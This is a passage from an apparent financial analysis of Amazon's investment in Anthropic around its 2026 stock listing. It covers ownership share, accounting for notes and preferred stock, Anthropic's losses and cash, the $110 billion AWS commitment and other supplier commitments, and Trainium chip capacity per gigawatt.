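At the projected 14.7%, Amazon would hold slightly more of Anthropic than Google. The projection assumed a public offering of 825 million shares at $74. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the selling shareholders sold about 980 million at $83. Because of the higher price, Anthropic needed to issue fewer shares in the private placement, which offset part of the increase in public shares. If the extra public shares were all new, Amazon's holding would be about 14.6% instead of 14.7%.

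Amazon's holding was worth roughly $220 billion at the offer price. CBS News reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly rose to $114.99. They closed at just over $97, which would make the holding worth nearly $260 billion.

Adjusted for an inferred stock split, the offer price was 41% higher than the $589.01 a share that Amazon paid in May. The Series H price and valuation imply about 1.6 billion shares, compared with about 18 billion at the listing. New shares explain only a small part of that increase, so Anthropic must have split its stock by about ten to one. Amazon's May price is therefore equivalent to $58.90 a share after the split.

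Nearly nine-tenths of Amazon's holding comes from the $8 billion it paid between 2023 and 2025, which accounts for 13% of Anthropic after the listing. The two purchases in 2026 cost more, $10 billion, but account for only about 1.6%.

The table shows Amazon's investment, in billions of dollars, from just before the April deal to the listing. The promised and paid columns include the $8 billion from earlier rounds.

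| Date | Event | Promised | Paid | Left in the facility | Open for Anthropic to draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2026 | Before the new deal | 8 | 8 | No facility yet | None |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon agrees to buy $5 billion of Series G stock and sets up the facility | Up to 33 | 13, once Amazon had paid for the stock | 20 | None |
| June 30, 2026 | Amazon has also bought $5 billion of Series H stock | Up to 33 | 18 | 15 | Unknown |
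| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic goes public | Up to 33, plus any new agreement | At least 18 | Up to 15, until about May 2029 | Unknown |

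## How the stake appears in each company's accounts

On June 30, 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion, more than ten times the $18 billion it had paid. The investment platform INDmoney took the figure from Amazon's second-quarter filing and split it into $92.5 billion of preferred stock and $97.9 billion of convertible notes. Only gains on the stock go straight into Amazon's profit, which is largely why its net income doubled in the second quarter and fell by two-thirds in the third.

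### How Amazon records the notes and the stock

According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, Amazon classifies the notes as "available-for-sale", a category for debt that the holder might sell before it falls due. Each quarter Amazon estimates their value and records it on its balance sheet. The notes have no market price, so Amazon bases the estimate on their terms, the prices of Anthropic's other securities, expected share sales, and the likely timing of a listing. It then applies a discount because the notes are hard to sell. Any rise in value goes into "accumulated other comprehensive income", a part of shareholders' equity that records certain gains and losses outside profit.

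When notes convert into preferred stock, Amazon records the stock at its estimated value that day and moves the gain into profit. In the first quarter of 2026, notes that had cost roughly $0.4 billion became stock worth about $4.9 billion, based on the balances in the filing. Amazon booked a gain of $4.5 billion, although most of it had built up in earlier quarters.

Amazon keeps its Anthropic preferred stock at the last recorded value until there is an "observable" change in price, such as from a new funding round, or until it judges that the stock has lost value. It records the adjustment in non-operating income, so the adjustment changes net income but not operating income.

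An investor with significant influence over a company normally uses a third approach, the equity method, and records its share of that company's profits and losses. Amazon does not use this method for its Anthropic stock, so Amazon's results do not include a share of Anthropic's losses.

The recorded value of the stock can therefore lag behind that of the notes. In the first quarter, Amazon marked up its stock by $12.3 billion, from $14.8 billion. The notes started at $45.8 billion and gained little more than $1 billion. This is probably because Amazon's year-end estimate for the notes already allowed for the Series G round of February 2026, while the stock could not be marked up until the round took place.

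### An example with round numbers

Suppose an investor buys 10 preferred shares in a startup for $100 and lends it another $100 through a note that converts into 10 more shares. A funding round then prices the shares at $30 each, half of the note converts, and a later round prices the shares at $20 each. The table excludes tax and discounts. In this example, both companies value the note at the price of the shares it converts into.

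| Event | Investor's profit | Investor's gains outside profit | Startup's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New round at $30 a share | +$200 on the stock | +$200 on the note | −$200 on the note |
| Half of the note converts | +$100 | −$100 | No change |
| Later round at $20 a share | −$150 on 15 shares | −$50 on the rest of the note | +$50 on the rest of the note |

At $30 a share, the note gives the investor a claim to shares worth $300. The startup borrowed only $100, so it records the other $200 as a loss. When the share price falls, the claim shrinks and the startup records a gain, even though its shares are worth less.

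A company does not revalue its own stock, so the startup records nothing for the investor's original 10 shares, and the investor's $200 profit on them has no matching loss at the startup. The startup's $200 loss on the note does match a gain at the investor, but the investor records that gain outside profit. None of these entries involves a payment between the two companies.

### Amazon's gains by quarter

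Amazon's first-quarter net income of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, made up of the $12.3 billion markup and $4.5 billion from converted notes. The gain was 42% of the $39.8 billion in pre-tax income reported in the filing. Fortune (2026) incorrectly described it as more than half.

At the end of March, Amazon carried the stake at $74.2 billion, with $42.2 billion in notes and $32.0 billion in preferred stock. That value was soon out of date, and Nolan (2026) noted in June, in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, that it still reflected the February funding round.

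The May round produced a much larger gain. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income that came "primarily" from Anthropic. The markup of the preferred stock that AllMind lists accounted for $50.5 billion of that other income.

The notes gained even more, rising from $42.2 billion to $97.9 billion. That increase matches the $55.7 billion pre-tax gain ($42.0 billion after tax) that Amazon recorded on its available-for-sale debt. None of this gain was in net income. Amazon's total pre-tax gain from Anthropic over the three months was about $106 billion, less than half of which counted as profit.

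In the third quarter, Amazon reported net income of $20.7 billion and did not mention a new gain on Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Amazon's gains on private investments at $62.9 billion for the first nine months of the year. The two stock markups in the first half account for $62.8 billion of that, leaving almost nothing for the third quarter. There was no new funding round to set a price for the stake. Amazon's profit also looked weaker beside that of the third quarter of 2025, which had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

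The notes kept rising in value during those months. Cape Fear Advisors reported in November that Amazon carried them at $146.2 billion. That is presumably their value on September 30, which would imply a third-quarter gain of about $48 billion not counted in profit.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's net income | 30.3 | 62.6 | 20.7 |
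| Anthropic gains in profit, before tax | 16.8 | About 50.5 | Close to zero |
| Estimated share of net income from Anthropic, after tax | 42% | 60% | Close to zero |
| Rise in the notes outside profit, before tax | About 1 | 55.7 | About 48 |
| Notes at quarter end | 42.2 | 97.9 | 146.2 |
| Preferred stock at quarter end | 32.0 | 92.5 | Probably still 92.5 |

The after-tax shares assume a 25% tax rate on the gains. Thrift (2026) reports in *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* that Amazon's first-half tax expense included $15.9 billion, mainly because of the Anthropic markups. This is about a quarter of the markups' value. Without Anthropic, Amazon's net income would have been around $18 billion in the first quarter and $25 billion in the second.

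By the end of September, Amazon was valuing its Anthropic preferred stock at about $56 a share and its notes at about $79 for each share they could convert into, even though the shares were much the same. Both figures are adjusted for Anthropic's later stock split. Amazon's profit alone did not reveal this difference.

### Anthropic's first-half loss

Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cited the S-1. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on something else, such as a share price) and SAFEs, under which investors pay now for shares they will receive later.

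Amazon's notes were probably the largest part. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The outstanding notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and could convert into about 1.84 billion shares, which would be worth $152.8 billion at the offer price of $83. Because the number of shares is fixed, the value of the shares Anthropic must issue rises with its share price.

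Anthropic settles the notes mainly by issuing shares, so it does not owe Amazon that much cash. The new shares leave its other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Amazon estimates that its notes gained about $57 billion in value in the first half. That gain cannot simply be subtracted from Anthropic's $72.4 billion, because each company estimates the notes' value separately. Amazon carried the notes at $146.2 billion when Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion, nearly $16 billion less.

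Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable and attributes its loss to the rising value of its stock. That rise accounts for $72.4 billion, most of the loss, but Anthropic would still have lost $8.3 billion without it. Mowshowitz also cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. This does not establish that Anthropic made a profit, because cash flow and profit can differ widely, for instance when a company pays employees partly in shares.

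### Gains without cash

Amazon received no cash from these gains. Its second-quarter cash flow statement subtracts $53.4 billion of non-operating income from net income of $62.6 billion when calculating cash from operations. Amazon paid Anthropic $10 billion for stock that quarter.

Amazon recorded $27.8 billion of income tax expense in the first half but paid only $4.0 billion in cash, and its deferred tax rose sharply. It will probably have to pay the tax on its Anthropic gains when it sells shares. Amazon has said it is holding its stake, so the gain remains unrealized (Liverance, 2026, *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*).

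The $72.4 billion charge measures how much the noteholders' claims had risen in value, and Anthropic spent none of it. The charge does not show what Claude cost to run or whether customers were paying enough to cover that cost.

### What changes from the fourth quarter

The listing on November 19 gave Anthropic's stock a daily market price. Amazon values its shares in other listed companies at quoted prices each quarter and records the changes in non-operating income. Its Class N shares in Anthropic do not trade on the Nasdaq, but because they generally become listed Class A shares when sold, Amazon will probably use the Class A price. Its profit would then rise or fall with that price every quarter.

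Most of Amazon's notes stayed outstanding after the listing. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus, notes for about 293 million shares converted, and notes for another 1.55 billion remained as "rollover notes". A 12% ownership cap limits how many can convert at once, and Amazon chose not to waive it. Amazon already owns 14.6% of Anthropic's issued shares, so the cap must be based on a broader share count than that figure.

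Applying 14.6% to the headline valuation of $1.5 trillion values the stake at roughly $220 billion, but that valuation includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Lichtenberg multiplied Amazon's 1.94 billion shares by the $83 offer price and got $161 billion. The unconverted notes were worth roughly another $128 billion, for a total of about $289 billion.

Amazon's fourth-quarter gain on Anthropic could be its largest yet. If Anthropic's shares end December at $83, Amazon's former preferred stock will have risen by about $44 billion from its last known value, and the notes that converted at the listing will add about $23 billion. The pretax total of $67 billion would exceed the second-quarter gain. At the first-day closing price of just over $97, the total would be about $94 billion.

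Later quarters could just as easily bring losses. Liverance calculated that each $1 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's shares by about $1.9 billion. A $10 fall over a quarter would therefore cut pre-tax profit by about $19 billion, more than two-thirds of Amazon's third-quarter operating profit. Thrift points to a precedent in 2022, when a fall in the value of Amazon's stake in Rivian, a listed maker of electric vehicles, contributed to a net loss for the year despite an operating profit.

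Amazon still accounts for the rollover notes under the old rule, so changes in their value stay out of its profit until the notes convert. The notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Each conversion will move some of the accumulated gain into profit, even if Anthropic's share price has not changed.

Anthropic still carries the rollover notes as a liability whose value changes with the market price of its shares. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.5 billion to that liability and to Anthropic's reported loss. The rise from $83 to the first-day close would add more than $20 billion if it lasted until the end of the quarter.

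## What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic will settle most of Amazon's notes in shares, but it has to pay for AWS in cash. In April, it promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. In its S-1, it specified at least $110 billion from May 2026 through April 2036, EconoTimes reported. It kept that figure in the first amended version a week later.

### The terms of the contract

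Anthropic owes Amazon the $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to the S-1 as quoted by Zinner. Anthropic could leave the agreement only if Amazon committed a serious breach and failed to fix it. If Anthropic spent less than it promised, it would have to make up the difference, even if another supplier offered better chips at half the price.

Neither company has announced yearly minimums, and the reports on the S-1 give only the ten-year total. A yearly schedule could make the contract much stricter. Suppose Anthropic used $5 billion of AWS services a year for five years and then $17 billion a year for the next five. Its total would be $110 billion, so it would owe nothing more under a single ten-year minimum. But under a yearly minimum of $11 billion, it would fall $6 billion short in each of the first five years and pay an extra $30 billion, unless the contract credited that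 money toward later use.

It is also unclear what counts toward the total. EconoTimes describes it as spending on AWS, which sells storage, databases and many other services besides AI chips. If all of these count, along with the capacity Anthropic was already renting before April, the minimum will be easier to reach. The companies also haven't disclosed the prices or whether they fall over time. A good price in 2026 could be a high one in the 2030s, when newer chips may do the same work for less.

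For Anthropic, the most important unknown is what happens if Amazon delivers late. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but neither Sean nor Zinner reports a similar right against Amazon. Zinner notes that the shortfall payment is subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", and a lower minimum after a delay could be one of them. Without such protection, Anthropic might have to pay for capacity it could not use.

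### What $110 billion buys

The minimum averages $11 billion a year over the contract. If the full 5 gigawatts ran for ten years, Anthropic would use 50 gigawatt-years, and $110 billion would work out to a cost of $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year.

That is far below the market price, which Amodei put at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion. Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, appears to be above the market price. If that paid only for the roughly 0.3 gigawatts in Memphis, the price was close to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, but it may have covered other capacity too. Anthropic also pays extra for flexibility. In its amended S-1, Anthropic said computing power under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term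 compute*.

Capacity under a long contract with Amazon should therefore be cheaper than SpaceX's, but a discount of around 80% on Amodei's prices is hard to believe. Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* raises the question of value, and the answer depends on how much capacity the $110 billion is supposed to cover. The table compares three possibilities.

| Capacity Anthropic uses until April 2036 | Gigawatt-years | Price per gigawatt-year if the bill were exactly $110 billion | Bill at Amodei's prices |
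|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts from the first day | 50 | $2.2 billion | $500–750 billion |
| 1 gigawatt at the start of 2027, rising steadily to 5 by the end of 2030 | About 39 | $2.8 billion | $390–580 billion |
| 1 gigawatt from the start of 2027, with no further growth | About 9.3 | $11.8 billion | $93–140 billion |

Construction time explains little of the gap, since even a four-year build-up raises the implied price to only $2.8 billion. Only the price in the last row is a normal market price. Anthropic expects nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026, so the minimum is roughly what it would cost to keep that first gigawatt until 2036.

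Trainium may well be cheaper than the chips Amodei had in mind, but even at half his prices, 5 gigawatts for ten years would cost $250 billion to $375 billion. Prices may also fall, especially for older chips near the end of the contract. For the full bill to be only $110 billion, however, the average price over ten years would have to be less than a quarter of Amodei's lower figure, even though Amazon would still be installing new chips.

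The $110 billion is therefore almost certainly a minimum, well below the cost of using the full 5 gigawatts, which would probably be several times as much. Amazon risks little by accepting a low minimum as long as other customers want the same capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost immediately (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

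### The promise in the AWS backlog

For Amazon, the commitment is part of the AWS backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but AWS has not yet earned. The backlog was $578 billion on September 30, 2026. According to 鲍, it had grown by at least 100% in a year, so it was no more than $289 billion in September 2025, seven months before the deal.

The backlog therefore grew by at least $289 billion over the year. The Anthropic contract can account for at most 38% of that growth, so most of it came from other customers or other contracts.

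Sean puts the Anthropic minimum at about 19% of the September backlog, which is slightly too high because the contract had already been running for five months. At an even pace, AWS would have earned about $4.6 billion of the minimum by then, leaving $105.4 billion, or 18% of the backlog.

Anthropic's minimum of $11 billion a year is about 6% of AWS's revenue, based on the $184 billion run rate that Amazon reported for the third quarter. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it does, the minimum will be about 3% of AWS's revenue by late 2028. Anthropic's actual spending could be a larger share, since it can buy far more than the minimum.

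Amazon is not guaranteed to receive the money in its backlog. Sean points out that a cloud company first has to build the capacity, connect it to power and hand it over. Zinner notes that a minimum gives the supplier a right to payment, but the customer must still have the money to pay. Almost a fifth of Amazon's backlog depends on one young company, so Amazon has good reason to care about Anthropic's finances, even apart from the shares it owns.

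### What Anthropic owes all its suppliers

Reporters who read the S-1 in late October gave totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $475 billion to roughly $800 billion, mostly because they counted different kinds of contract.

The lowest figure, from Kahn, covers cloud computing. The minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the full value of the SpaceX contracts account for $389.9 billion of it. The other $85 billion or so includes deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

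Kahn's higher figure, "as much as $750 billion", also includes deals to lease chips. Forlini reports two amounts that would bring the $475 billion to $750.2 billion. One is $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners provide and manage data centers for Anthropic's own use. The other is the estimate of up to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion matches a different sum that uses a wider count of leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Adding these to the $475 billion gives $796 billion. This sum probably leaves out the estimate for Google's chips, which Anthropic did not include in its table of contractual commitments.

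Anthropic put its own total for purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Deals signed after June 30 probably explain most of the increase from $800 billion.

| Date of the figure (2026) | Total ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | At least 475 | Cloud computing purchases |
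| October 26 | 542–567 | $417 billion of signed deals, plus the estimate for Google's chips |
| October 26 | Up to 750 | Cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| October 28 | Roughly 800 | Probably cloud purchases, plus all leases that had not started by June 30 |
| November 2 | 895.4 | All signed purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | 900.9 | The same, updated |

The November total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing but does not count as a commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

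Anthropic may never have to pay some of the $900.9 billion. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) attributes about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total to arrangements that can still end early or that depend on conditions not yet met. Excluding those arrangements leaves about $682 billion.

The Amazon minimum is only 12% of the November 10 total, although AWS is Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, noted that Anthropic would spend more on Google's chips than on Amazon, and more on SpaceX as well. But the SpaceX comparison sets the most Anthropic could pay SpaceX against the least it could pay Amazon. If Anthropic used all 5 gigawatts at close to Amodei's prices, Amazon would be its largest supplier.

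### Revenue, costs and cash

Zinner estimates that Anthropic spent about $9 billion of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue on computing and infrastructure. Kahn's figures imply $12.1 billion, but the amount Kahn gives for research probably includes some expenses other than computing. Quarterly figures fit Zinner's estimate better, since Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter and Anthropic spent less in the first.

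In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs equaled 55% of its revenue, down from about 200% a year earlier. The share fell because Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance and its revenue then grew faster than its computing costs.

In the third quarter the share rose to 58%, and Nolan reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. About half of the computing bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity under short-term commitments. Operating costs also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

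At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. It had so much left because much of the money was recent, including $95 billion from its two funding rounds in 2026.

The stock market listing then raised about $79 billion for the company itself, and the private placement was worth another $26 billion. If the placement went ahead as planned, Anthropic had about $237 billion to cover its costs from October onward, before fees and without using any credit.

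Suppliers expect $70.7 billion from Anthropic in the 12 months after September 30, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. They expect almost all of the remaining $449 billion between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the bills through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support them.

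That is two and a half times the run rate of $81 billion that Anthropic reported for October 31. Anthropic would reach it in a year if it kept adding $10 billion a month, as it did in October. To reach it by the spring of 2029, halfway through the period, Anthropic would have to grow a little over 40% a year. That is far slower than its growth so far, but very fast for a company its size.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

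Much of what Anthropic owes suppliers is fixed for years, but many of its customers can leave at short notice. If those customers cut their spending by 30%, Anthropic would lose that revenue almost immediately but would still owe Amazon the same minimum payment. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Customers have reasons to cut back on AI spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consulting firm Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, a modest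 amount given that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

So far, existing customers have been spending much more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September. This means that a group of customers was spending about nine times what the same group had spent earlier, normally a year before, even after subtracting the revenue from those who left. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had each brought in over $10 million. But a customer whose spending has grown ninefold also has more to cut, and the retention figure doesn't show what these companies would do in a recession or after a competitor's price cut.

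Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable. According to Kahn, it offers companies lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. But the $10.8 billion that customers had contracted for in June would cover only about one year of the Amazon minimum, or 15% of what all suppliers expect in the year to September 2027.

The flexibility of part of the computing bill also eases the mismatch. Short-term capacity, the most expensive kind, made up half of the cost in the third quarter, and Anthropic could drop it fairly quickly if demand fell. But Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, which will gradually leave the company with fewer ways to cut costs in a bad year.

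At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic based its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. But he said this before Anthropic signed the Amazon contract and made many of its other large commitments.

Anthropic would need about $73 billion a year from customers to avoid running out of money before the end of 2030. This assumes that its costs other than supplier commitments stay at their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charge, or about $23 billion a year. With the $451.6 billion for suppliers, it would have to pay about $548 billion by the end of 2030. It has about $237 billion, so it would need another $311 billion from customers over the period.

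Anthropic's revenue was already running above that level in October. If it stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic could pay its bills through 2030 and have about $33 billion left, though it would then face another $449 billion in commitments. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $139 billion short by the end of 2030.

This rough test leaves out taxes and any computing Anthropic has not yet promised to buy, and it treats employees' share-based pay as cash. It also excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside the November total. If $150 billion of those came due before 2031, Anthropic would need about $108 billion a year from customers instead of $73 billion.

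Spread evenly, the Amazon minimum comes to $11 billion a year, less than 14% of Anthropic's October run rate. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would owe AWS about $47 billion, roughly a tenth of what it has promised suppliers over that period. Anthropic could probably pay Amazon even after a serious fall in revenue, as long as it did not also have to pay its other suppliers in full.

Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and the remaining $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion, according to Zinner.

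The Broadcom money is a loan for chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.54 billion after five years. The loan would help Anthropic through a temporary fall in demand, but it would make a lasting fall more expensive.

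## The chips and the five gigawatts

Anthropic's commitment to AWS covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. It also covers "tens of millions" of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

### How a Trainium chip works

Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips each have eight large cores, while Nvidia's H100 spreads its matrix arithmetic over 528 smaller units. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (2024) that a few large cores generally suit language models better because they take less work to control. This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Amodei.

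Most of the computation happens in each core's tensor engine, a grid of 128 by 128 small calculators. The core loads some of the model's parameters into the grid and then feeds in numbers that represent the text. At each step, every calculator multiplies the number that reaches it by its own parameter, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to its neighbor. The grid can therefore do 16,384 multiplications at once without going back to memory for each one. Other units in the core handle averages, simple functions and custom code at the same time.

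The calculators sit idle if numbers arrive too slowly. Each core has a small, very fast memory on the chip, but the model is stored in stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the chip. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), a Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can read 4.9 terabytes a second. At that speed, the chip takes about 29 milliseconds to read all 144 gigabytes once.

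For every word fragment a model generates, the chip has to read the parameters the model uses from memory. If those parameters filled one chip's memory, the chip could generate at most about 34 fragments a second for a single user, however fast it could multiply. Operators increase the chip's total output by serving many users with each read, and they speed up each answer by splitting the model across chips.

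Large models have to be split across several chips anyway. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which takes seven Trainium3 chips.

### From chips to clusters

Chips that run a model together constantly exchange results, so they need fast links. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and joins four servers into an "UltraServer" of 64 chips, where each chip connects directly to up to six neighbors. Messages to more distant chips pass through other chips, which slows "mixture of experts" models because they send each word fragment to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different chips.

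With Trainium3, Amazon added switches that cut the number of steps between chips. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes an air-cooled version that links 64 chips and a liquid-cooled one that links 144. Patel, Nishball and Chu expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to be in the air-cooled version, because it fits into existing data centers.

A network joins the UltraServers into a cluster. For the 64-chip Trainium2 version, that network runs at about one twenty-fifth the speed of the links inside each UltraServer. Engineers try to keep the most frequent data exchanges within an UltraServer and use the slower network for the rest, such as combining the adjustments that different groups of chips make to a model during training.

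### Trainium2, Trainium3, Trainium4 and Nvidia

The table gives peak figures per chip. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Chips usually calculate faster but less precisely when they use fewer bits for each number. The Trainium4 figures are calculated from the multiples that AWS announced on December 1, 2026, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. The GB300's 4-bit compute, bandwidth and power figures are Nvidia's specifications.

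| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 | Nvidia GB300, per AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflops) | About 1.3 at 8 bits | 2.5 at 8 or 4 bits | About 25 at 4 bits | About 5 at 8 bits, 15 at 4 bits |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 2.9 | 4.9 | About 24.5 | 8 |
| Power (kilowatts) | About 0.5 | About 1.2, including its share of server and network | Twice as efficient as Trainium3 | Up to 1.4 |
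| Availability | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 | 2025 |

A GB300 chip has about twice the memory and 8-bit compute of a Trainium3. Amazon makes up for this by linking more chips. Its largest Trainium3 UltraServer has a peak of 362 petaflops (Amazon, *Trainium3 UltraServers now available*, 2025), about the same as Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system.

On December 1, AWS began offering Vera Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's GB300, and said it was two and a half times as good at inference. Trainium4 should narrow the gap with Nvidia, but AWS does not expect to have it in production until the second half of 2027. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that AWS originally aimed for six times Trainium3's compute and is now promising ten. AWS also plans to link as many as 1,152 Trainium4 chips, eight times as many as in the largest Trainium3 system.

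### What Graviton does

An AI chip needs a general-purpose processor to start its programs, prepare data and handle storage. In the 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer, 36 Graviton4 processors do this, one for every four Trainium chips. Trainium2 servers use Intel processors.

Graviton is also useful for work that doesn't run on AI chips. When Claude works as a programming agent, it writes code on an AI chip, but a general-purpose processor can run the code and its tests. Databases, websites and the systems that sort training data need general-purpose processors too.

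Graviton4 has 96 cores, so 20 million cores would be about 208,000 processors, enough for 833,000 Trainium3 chips at the ratio above. Neither company has said how many of Anthropic's cores will do this job and how many will run other software.

### Project Rainier

Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic. Its main site is on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) puts the site at 1,200 acres, with 30 planned buildings. Seven were running when Amazon announced the launch in October 2025, and they held nearly half a million chips.

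SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon expected more than a million chips by the end of that year. By April 2026, Anthropic was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Some were outside Indiana. Semafor's *AWS massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* describes a cluster spread over several states, with one site in Pennsylvania.

Most of Rainier's chips do inference. According to Semafor, Anthropic moves some of them to training runs in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more people use Claude. This uses chips that would otherwise be idle at night, but it also means the million chips were never all available for training one model.

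Rainier also runs part of a newer kind of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts is much like inference. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic generates them on both Trainium2 and Trainium3. They say Trainium has historically been less suitable for research training, where scientists keep changing the model's design.

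### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

A Trainium2 chip draws about 500 watts on its own. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 64-chip UltraServer draws 48 kilowatts, or 750 watts per chip, once its processors, links and other parts are included.

Networking outside the server adds a little more. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the first seven buildings had 398 megawatts of power for computing equipment. With nearly 500,000 chips, that is about 800 watts each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally adds about 20% for cooling and electrical losses at Amazon's sites, which brings the total to about 960 watts per chip.

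Semafor's figures for Rainier support this estimate. An Amazon engineer told the outlet that the cluster needed roughly a gigawatt and could reach 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 million petaflops. About a million Trainium2 chips would provide that much peak compute, so the cluster would need roughly 1,000 watts per chip.

The figure for Trainium3 is less certain. Epoch AI projects that 14 more buildings at New Carlisle will add 888 megawatts, and it estimates their compute by assuming they use Trainium3 chips. At the speed AWS publishes for the chip, that much compute would take about 730,000 chips, which works out to 1.2 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

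| Chip | What the power figure includes | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 1 gigawatt | Chips in 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Computing and networking | 0.80 | 1.25 million | 6.25 million |
| Trainium2 | The same, plus cooling | 0.96 | 1.04 million | 5.2 million |
| Trainium3 | Computing and networking | 1.20 | 0.83 million | 4.2 million |
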